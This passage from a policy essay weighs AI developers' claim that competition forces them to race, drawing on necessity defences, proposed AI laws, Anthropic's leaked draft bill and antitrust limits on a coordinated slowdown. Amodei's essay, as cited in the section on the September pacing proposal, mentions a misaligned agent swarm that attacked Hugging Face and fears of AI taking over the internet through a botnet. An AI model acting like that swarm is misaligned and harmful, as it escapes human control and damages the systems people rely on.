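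In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit was stricter with political protesters. Thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson in 1989, chanted slogans against American involvement in El Salvador and splashed fake blood on the walls. Three of them pleaded necessity. The court held that when protesters break an unrelated law to change a government policy, lobbying Congress always counts as a legal alternative, however unlikely it is to succeed. Judge Boochever wrote both this opinion and the one that let Contento-Pachon argue that the police were corrupt.

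The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because corrupt police are failing to do their job, while a legislature that turns down a protester's request may be doing its job properly and can change its mind. So a developer should be slower to give up on a democratic government than on a rival. As a moral rule, though, *Schoon* is too strict, because under it no amount of failure would count as evidence of futility. The approach in Taylor's case is fairer, since it lets a jury consider years of unsuccessful effort.

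A developer that has made a specific offer and received a clear refusal need not keep repeating it. It should try again when something relevant changes, such as a serious accident, a better method of verification or a new government. It must also consider more than one way out. The court in *Lovercamp* required more than proof that complaining to the staff was useless, and also asked whether the women had had time to go to a judge. Likewise, a developer that can show that all its rivals refused must still explain why it could not have asked the government to slow them all down.

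## Going to government for protection

A developer whose rivals refuse to slow down can ask a government to make them do so. A law can bind every competitor in its jurisdiction at the same time, so none of them has to trust another's promise. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei gave much the same reason for wanting legislation in November. He argued that even if most companies behave safely, one that doesn't is enough to put the public at risk.

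The butcher who sells bad meat because a cheaper competitor does could ask the town to inspect every butcher's shop. If the town agreed, he could sell good meat again without going bankrupt. If he never asks, his claim that competition leaves him no choice is hard to believe.

### The petitioner helps to write the rule

Getting regulation can take much longer than getting help from the police. Threatening a witness was already a crime when Farrell sat in the public gallery, so Hudson and Taylor would only have been asking the police to enforce the law. A developer usually needs a new law, which can take years. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, compares legislatures to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A company that expects to need a law next year therefore has good reason to ask for it now.

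A developer also helps to write the rule that will restrain it and could gain from loopholes, unlike a frightened witness who relies on the law against intimidation. AI companies can influence the drafting because they have lobbyists and lawyers, and know far more about their own models than legislators do. We therefore have to look at what a developer asked for as well as whether it asked. A simple test is to imagine that the government grants the whole request, and then ask whether the developer could bear the consequences of slowing down.

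Whether government can protect a developer depends partly on which rivals the developer fears, since Congress cannot restrain a laboratory in China. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection against the theft of American models.

### What the developers asked for

For several years Anthropic asked for little more than transparency. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so strict rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

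In June 2026 he said it was time for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Models above a certain threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

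This would remove one reason to cut corners, because a company could not get ahead by skipping the tests. It would do less to slow development. The FAA can ground a dangerous aeroplane, but it doesn't limit how fast Boeing designs the next one. Similarly, under the June plan developers could have kept racing to train new models internally. Amodei acknowledged that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon.

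The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI published proposals at about the same time, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of sale. Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and based on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. It would certify companies and countries, and those that failed to comply could lose access to the best models and to markets.

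A voluntary review does little to protect a developer from a rival that declines to take part, so Hassabis's plan would relieve the pressure only once it became compulsory. Altman's forum has the widest reach of the three and could in principle restrain a careless developer abroad, but it needs many governments to agree, which he could not expect soon.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, made a more modest request for help in building the tools for a slowdown. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the signatories included the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

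Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Days earlier, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft had backed another open letter, which presented openly available models as the path to safety.

Even if the US government had granted everything the letter's signatories asked for, every company could still have raced until the tools were ready, and afterwards too unless someone made them slow down.

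Amodei's essay of 30 November comes much closer to asking for protection from the race. He wants legislation, applying only to companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

1. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.
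2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block both the release of a model and its training, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This is the rule for which Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
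5. The government would limit how fast capabilities grow across the industry.

In September Amodei had suggested setting the last of these limits either by capping the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities or by stopping models at certain levels of capability until their safety and security caught up. By November, Parekh writes, he preferred the capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh thinks that the thresholds and the power to block training together come close to a licence to train.

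If Congress passed all this, an American developer could no longer say that its American competitors forced it to hurry. The June proposal would have left that excuse mostly intact.

Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that they gave government no role and proposed no means of enforcement. This is odd, because their company had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Their proposal amounts to an offer to rivals, which has its own value, but not a request for government protection.

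### Washington's answer

The Trump administration had already made its view of AI regulation fairly clear. Its *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* opens by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance". Parekh says the order was meant to curtail state AI laws. Parekh also recalls that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax.

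In practice the government was less consistent. Axios reports that officials privately thought a hands-off approach untenable, and that during the summer they twice restricted or delayed access to new models because of fears about hacking, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So the government could hold back a model when it wanted to, even without a law designed for it.

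On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
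- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, though antitrust law may limit what they can agree on at these meetings. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described the accord to journalists as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

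None of the four layers obliges anyone to slow down. The outside auditors might make a later slowdown easier to verify, but telling developers to police themselves is not much help when they say their competitors leave them no choice. Police would have been giving similar advice if they had told Hudson and Taylor to look after each other.

The accord therefore gives developers some evidence that asking this administration for protection is futile. It is weaker evidence than Lovercamp's complaints provided, because Amodei had been asking for a binding regulator for less than four months, and Congress can act on its own initiative.

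Several bills were already before Congress or planned. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require government-licensed outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. Representative Ted Lieu linked the employees' letter to his proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, it would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent systems and any others that show listed warning signs, and create a federal department for AI.

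The two parties in the Senate were discussing their own safety bill, but Gold (2026) reported in September that they disagreed about how far it should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Their Senate leader's office has promised to make AI a top priority, but Trump could still veto whatever they pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected a veto and thought it possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would vote to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen what their inaction led to. Either way, the change in Congress obliges developers to ask the government for protection again, even if they could fairly have given up in October.

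### Lobbying in the other direction

The companies' earlier dealings with legislators look different. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue developers.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In a letter of 21 August 2024 to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked in July for amendments, including one to stop the state from enforcing the rules before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made some of the changes, Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the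 bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Amodei has since defended Anthropic's conduct as pragmatic. In a post that appears in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he says the company sought the strictest rules that were politically realistic, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates attacked it for this.

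In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and replace them with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. It argued that a patchwork of state rules would burden American developers and help China. A patchwork is a nuisance, but OpenAI's objection would be easier to accept if it had pressed for a strict federal law. A company that feels trapped in a race should want one strong rule in place of weak or inconsistent ones, and OpenAI was asking for almost no rules. Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress that year to block state laws without passing a federal one.

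AI companies, their executives and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million that year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. The group says it wants a single national framework so that America stays ahead of China. Meta set up its own campaign groups. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

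The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, and it would be unfair to treat every donation by an executive as company policy. But Brockman also signed the White House accord for OpenAI and co-wrote its essay on limiting AI. He tells the public that AI needs shared limits but has helped pay for campaigns against a politician who tried to impose some, and he should explain why. He may have changed his mind after the summer's accidents, as Amodei did about slowing down, in which case he should stop paying for the campaigns.

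Companies that agree on a principle may still disagree about a bill. All three chief executives said in the summer that outsiders should test frontier models. But Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts bill that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

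### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's record became harder to defend on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

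Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that even if this threshold had been met, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model. The court would have given no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

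This reverses the burden of proof in Amodei's comparison with aircraft. A manufacturer has to show that an aeroplane is safe before it carries passengers, whereas Anthropic's bill would have let a model go ahead unless the government could show that it was about to cause a disaster.

The evaluators were another weak point. Under the FRONTIER Act they would need a licence, but under Anthropic's bill they could certify themselves. Developers could also pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

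Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's. Anthropic's bill would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to tighten standards later. Hashim credits it, though, with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

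An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, then gave a fuller explanation, quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft turned Anthropic's June proposal into legal language at policymakers' request and did not include everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include, and the damage threshold came from existing California law. He also said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state laws untouched. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety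 bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some of this is reasonable, because turning an essay into a statute takes time, and a government that can stop any model can also use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Hashim thinks the bill reads like the work of a company that a capricious administration has already targeted. Contento-Pachon similarly worried that the people he asked for help might hurt him. But Anthropic could have protected itself in other ways. Mowshowitz suggests letting the government stop a dangerous model at once and the developer challenge the decision quickly in court, because some mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo. Amodei's November principles include a defined procedure for the same purpose, without requiring an imminent disaster.

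Amodei later conceded in the same post that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as a finished bill, and that its provisions on state law were too broad. He now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Mowshowitz quotes him, so that states can go further in most areas. He also says that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause.

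### Does asking for a weak rule count?

Asking for a weak rule can be a sincere attempt to get help if the rule leaves room for a better one. Legislators often start with something small, and the transparency laws Anthropic supported gave the public information that later helped make the case for stricter laws.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a strong law by 4. If passing the weak law doesn't affect the chance of getting the strong one, a developer should support both. But if the weak law would rule out the strong one, it is worth having only when the strong law's chance of passing is below 25%, since 25% of 4 points is 1 point. At 40%, holding out for the strong law would reduce the risk by 1.6 points on average, 0.6 more than the weak law would.

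Anthropic's draft risked doing this, because it would have removed the states' power to stop a model and left only Congress able to strengthen the rules. The company's defence is that Congress would not pass anything better, which is a claim of futility and needs the same kind of evidence as any other. A Republican and a Democrat had already introduced a stronger bill in July. That doesn't prove Congress would have passed it, but it does make it hard to say that nobody would consider one. By the time of the leak, there had also been alarming accidents over the summer, and Anthropic's own chief executive had called for a slowdown.

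So the draft does little to support a race excuse. Even if Congress had enacted it in full, Anthropic's rivals could have trained new models as fast as before, so the company would still have been under the pressure it complains of. The November principles would relieve that pressure, at least from competition within the United States. But they are only an outline, and Anthropic has yet to show that it will fight for them in a bill.

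### The charge of helping incumbents

Critics often suspect that the big AI companies want regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company wants the government to require everyone to do the testing it already does. Amodei complained in September that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control, even when it advocates well-considered regulation.

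A request for protection still counts when the motive is mixed, as when a driver calls the police partly because he hopes for a reward. A rule that would really slow every leading developer would give each of them a way out, whatever its supporters hoped to gain. But some rules suit incumbents much better than others, so suspected self-interest is a reason to read the rule carefully.

Testing and certification cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they burden the small one more. A capability threshold burdens the leader more, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait until its safeguards are good enough while its competitors catch up. If Anthropic were six months ahead, a six-month wait could erase its lead. Exempting developers far from the frontier, as Amodei proposes, would also spare most startups. A leader could still try to get the threshold set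 just above its own next model, which is a good reason to let an independent agency choose it.

The capture charge is therefore strongest against rules that do least to slow the race. If a developer asks only for audits by evaluators it pays, it gets a certificate that reassures customers, and it keeps racing. Karpf is right to worry about this even when the evaluators are honest. Bank supervisors have authority because the government requires banks to let them in, but he expects evaluators who depend on the industry to end up working for it or outmatched by it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

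He concludes that AI companies should not shape their own regulation at all. That may go too far, since legislators need someone to explain how frontier models work. But a company can ask for protection without drafting the law itself. It can endorse a bill someone else wrote, testify for it, accept amendments that make it stricter, and stop funding its opponents. In early December, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support the five measures in his November essay, and said that this would soon be clear. The new Congress will give the company a chance to keep that promise by supporting a bill it did not draft.

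## Agreements between companies and the antitrust obstacle

A developer can approach its rivals without waiting for Congress. But antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back better or cheaper products, so a developer may argue that the law has closed this avenue of escape. The heads of the leading companies came close to testing that claim in September 2026, when they agreed publicly that AI should advance more slowly, and some of their own customers sued them within a week.

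### The week of 12 September

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that a few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, published a post in favour of working with other frontier developers, with or without the government's help. He also supported international efforts to determine "when and how development should slow or stop".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

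1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

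The antitrust problem comes from coordination between companies. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of it were "legally challenging". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted the US government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them. The government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but it would not have to take part.

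The replies came the same day. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the outside evaluators. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to the standards body he had proposed in the summer. Meta's Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

On Monday 14 September Altman said that OpenAI did not think it needed an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. On Tuesday Lehane told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he saw no need for a waiver and said that airlines also help each other with safety. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) covered a report that the companies had privately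 discussed creating a new safety body.

Amodei thought some of the coordination needed legal permission, and Altman thought the companies could begin without it. They could both be right, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety, while Amodei also wanted limits on speed. Airlines, for example, can tell each other about a faulty part with little legal risk, but they would be in serious trouble if they agreed to fly fewer planes.

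### Why a pause can look like a cartel

The main American antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the justification.

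Suppose the only two butchers in a town agree that neither will sell more than 50 kilos of meat a day. Meat becomes scarce and the price goes up. This is an output restriction, which courts normally treat as illegal per se, and the butchers could not defend it by arguing that people should eat less meat. A joint pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead warns that if a court saw the pause as an output restriction, it would find the agreement illegal without asking whether it made anyone safer.

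He takes the rule from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that output limits are "ordinarily condemned" in this way. The case concerned a college sports association that limited how many football games its members could show on television. The court still applied the rule of reason, because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some things, but the association lost anyway. Developers would find it hard to get even the rule of reason applied, since they already sell AI models without any agreement on pace.

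The rule of reason might not save a pause either, because it counts only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would worsen engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in passing the act that competition serves the public, and the court said that anyone who thought their industry was an exception should take the argument to Congress.

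The race excuse closely resembles the engineers' argument. A developer that blames its rivals for its speed is saying that competition makes its industry dangerous. An antitrust court would probably refuse to consider that argument, even though it is the developer's best moral explanation for its conduct.

Felstead sees a possible difference, since the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. He thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more favorably if it began only when a model failed a test. This may be too hopeful, because a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer. The difference is mainly scale, which could still matter to a judge who believed the developers' warnings.

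Developers have a better argument for agreeing on safety tests than for agreeing on the pace of development. If customers cannot tell which models are safe, a common test helps them choose, which improves competition. That argument does not establish that companies may also agree on when to release their next models.

Felstead mainly argues that whatever makes a pause effective also makes it easier to attack in court. Each developer needs to know that the others have committed themselves, to hear when one of their models fails a test, to check that they have really stopped, and to be sure that cheating has consequences. A plaintiff under section 1 must prove an agreement, and the arrangements that meet these needs would all help prove one. Developers could not rely on a vague understanding, although it would be safer legally.

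The antitrust problem is smaller if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would slow if it could see the others slowing. Each could let outside evaluators publish what they find, without promising its rivals anything. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies also need penalties, which are harder to defend. Courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that kept to an illegal agreement could not sue a rival that broke it.

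Judges have good reasons to be suspicious when competitors cite safety to justify an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls, under what was supposed to be a cooperative programme for cleaner air. The companies settled. An antitrust specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

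### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their only claim is that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, an injunction against the agreement, and damages of three times what customers lost.

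These plaintiffs say they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually complain of a higher price. The complaint calls this a "quality-adjusted overcharge" (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs concede that the effect has not yet reached any product, since AI models take months to develop, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' investments and release plans.

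The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Lehane's remarks about the talks, and allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

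When Levine updated his account on 3 October, the companies had received the complaint but not answered it, and no judge had ruled on any of the allegations. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is due on 23 December.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff needs facts suggesting that competitors agreed, and that similar behavior alone is not enough. In September 2026 the executives endorsed a slower pace in general, but they did not say in their published replies how much slower, from what date, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A judge could conclude that three executives had approved of a fourth's essay without agreeing to slow down.

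If the companies did not agree to anything, they avoid liability, but they cannot then cite September as the moment when they took the way out. If they did agree on a slowdown, they have a much stronger answer to the charge that they never tried, but a weaker defence against the lawsuit.

The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver against him. According to Stan, they argue that the request shows the companies knew the coordination was legally risky, and that going ahead anyway shows intent. This argument could discourage people under threat from asking the authorities before acting, which is what we want them to do. But Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not oppose the companies' seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption, and that their complaint is that the companies did not wait for an answer.

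They also do not claim that the danger is imaginary. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Karpf had raised much the same objection the day before the filing.

### The request for an exemption

AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" means trying to keep competitors from catching up. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development. Senator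 Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao reached a similar conclusion in a left-leaning magazine. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they do not reject safety talks and offer a way to structure them until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

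Whether an antitrust exemption would shield the leading companies from competition depends on what it allowed. If they only agreed to slow themselves down, everyone else would find it easier to catch up. If they could also agree on who gets advanced chips, or set standards that no newcomer could afford to meet, they could keep the market for themselves. They might also use the meetings to discuss prices. Amodei publicly asked for a waiver covering certain conversations, which is much narrower than the exemption Law360 describes. The companies' critics are right to distrust the broad version.

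Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed something much narrower. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But the Banks–Schiff bill would not let the companies agree on a slower pace.

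Ferguson's suspicion is understandable, but the two requests can be compatible. A company might want permission to coordinate now because regulation will take years. If that is its reason, it should accept an exemption that expires when the regulation takes effect, covers only safety and pace, and lets officials attend the meetings. Ferguson would have much stronger grounds for suspicion if a company refused those conditions.

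Most antitrust specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a special exemption. Several thought the rule of reason could already deal with genuine safety cooperation. The most common suggestion was official guidance, which agencies can change more easily than Congress can amend a statute. One respondent cited the engineers' case and warned against letting officials trade competition for safety, because they would soon do the same for other social goals. Another wanted binding regulation in advance, arguing that the big developers had shown they could not be relied on to put safety first.

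### Is an unlawful way out reasonably open?

When a defendant claims duress, American courts ask whether they had a reasonable, *legal* alternative. A defendant does not lose the defence for failing to commit a different crime. If a direct pact between developers would be illegal, the ordinary legal test would not require them to make one.

The moral question is less clear-cut. A getaway driver whose only escape is to steal a bicycle should probably steal it, because helping an armed robbery is much worse. A developer that says it must build dangerous AI because the alternative is a catastrophe could more easily defend an unlawful pause than an unlimited race. Still, we should hesitate to demand an unlawful pause. It is also dangerous for large companies to decide for themselves which laws they may break for good ends, and an injunction could end the pause at the worst moment, when one company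 has already fallen behind.

Antitrust law does not prohibit every form of coordination between developers. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, because several existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. A developer that blames antitrust law for not coordinating should therefore be able to say which lawful options it tried.

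**Slowing alone** carries almost no risk under section 1, which applies only to agreements. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay needed no waiver. A company may also see that its rivals have slowed and independently decide to do the same. It has to be more careful when announcing the conditions under which it would slow. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude, because its chief executive had explained to investors on a conference call how the two could end their price war. A developer's statement that it would slow down if others did is similar in form, so it carries some risk. The developer can reduce that risk by addressing its offer to the government, for example by saying that it would support a law that slowed everyone equally.

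**Lobbying the government together** is nearly as safe. The Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even if the law they want would reduce competition. In the first case, railway companies had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. AI companies could likewise draft a joint request for a limit on how fast they all develop AI and lobby for it openly. Felstead writes that if Congress then required them to stop at certain levels of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

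The protection covers the request, but it does not let the companies slow down together until the request is granted. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington defence lawyers who had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The boycott was illegal even though the lawyers were trying to influence the government. The protection is also weaker when companies try to influence a private standards body. In 1988 the court denied it to a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a fire-safety association's meeting with people who would vote against plastic conduit. Hassabis's standards body would need safeguards against companies packing its meetings in the same way.

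Antitrust law therefore gives developers no excuse for failing to ask for a common speed limit together.

**Getting the government's opinion first** suits a plan that goes beyond lobbying. A company can describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC can give advisory opinions. Both agencies can also publish general guidance. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead suggested they announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors.

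The two agencies can answer quickly when they choose to. During the Covid-19 pandemic they promised to respond within seven days to questions about joint public health projects. A favorable letter would make a plan less risky, though customers and state governments could still sue. To request one, the companies would also have to write the plan down. The administration's "moat-digging" remark suggests that it might refuse, but a refusal would at least be evidence that this route was closed.

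The president could offer stronger protection. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and a company that follows one has a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. It is uncertain whether an AI slowdown would qualify, but if it did, companies could get an antitrust waiver without a new law.

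The White House accord does not remove the antitrust obstacle, because a president's approval does not make an agreement between competitors legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support the price of petrol. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

**Separate contracts with one auditor** are riskier. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses, and other developers stop work on similar models. Felstead thinks the scheme is easier to defend if each company signs only with the auditor, but one company's failure would still stop another's work, much as a pact between them would. A contract that stopped a company only when its own model failed would carry less antitrust risk. It might also sacrifice less coordination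 than it seems to, because if the leading American companies are within a few months of one another, their models should start to fail the same test at about the same time.

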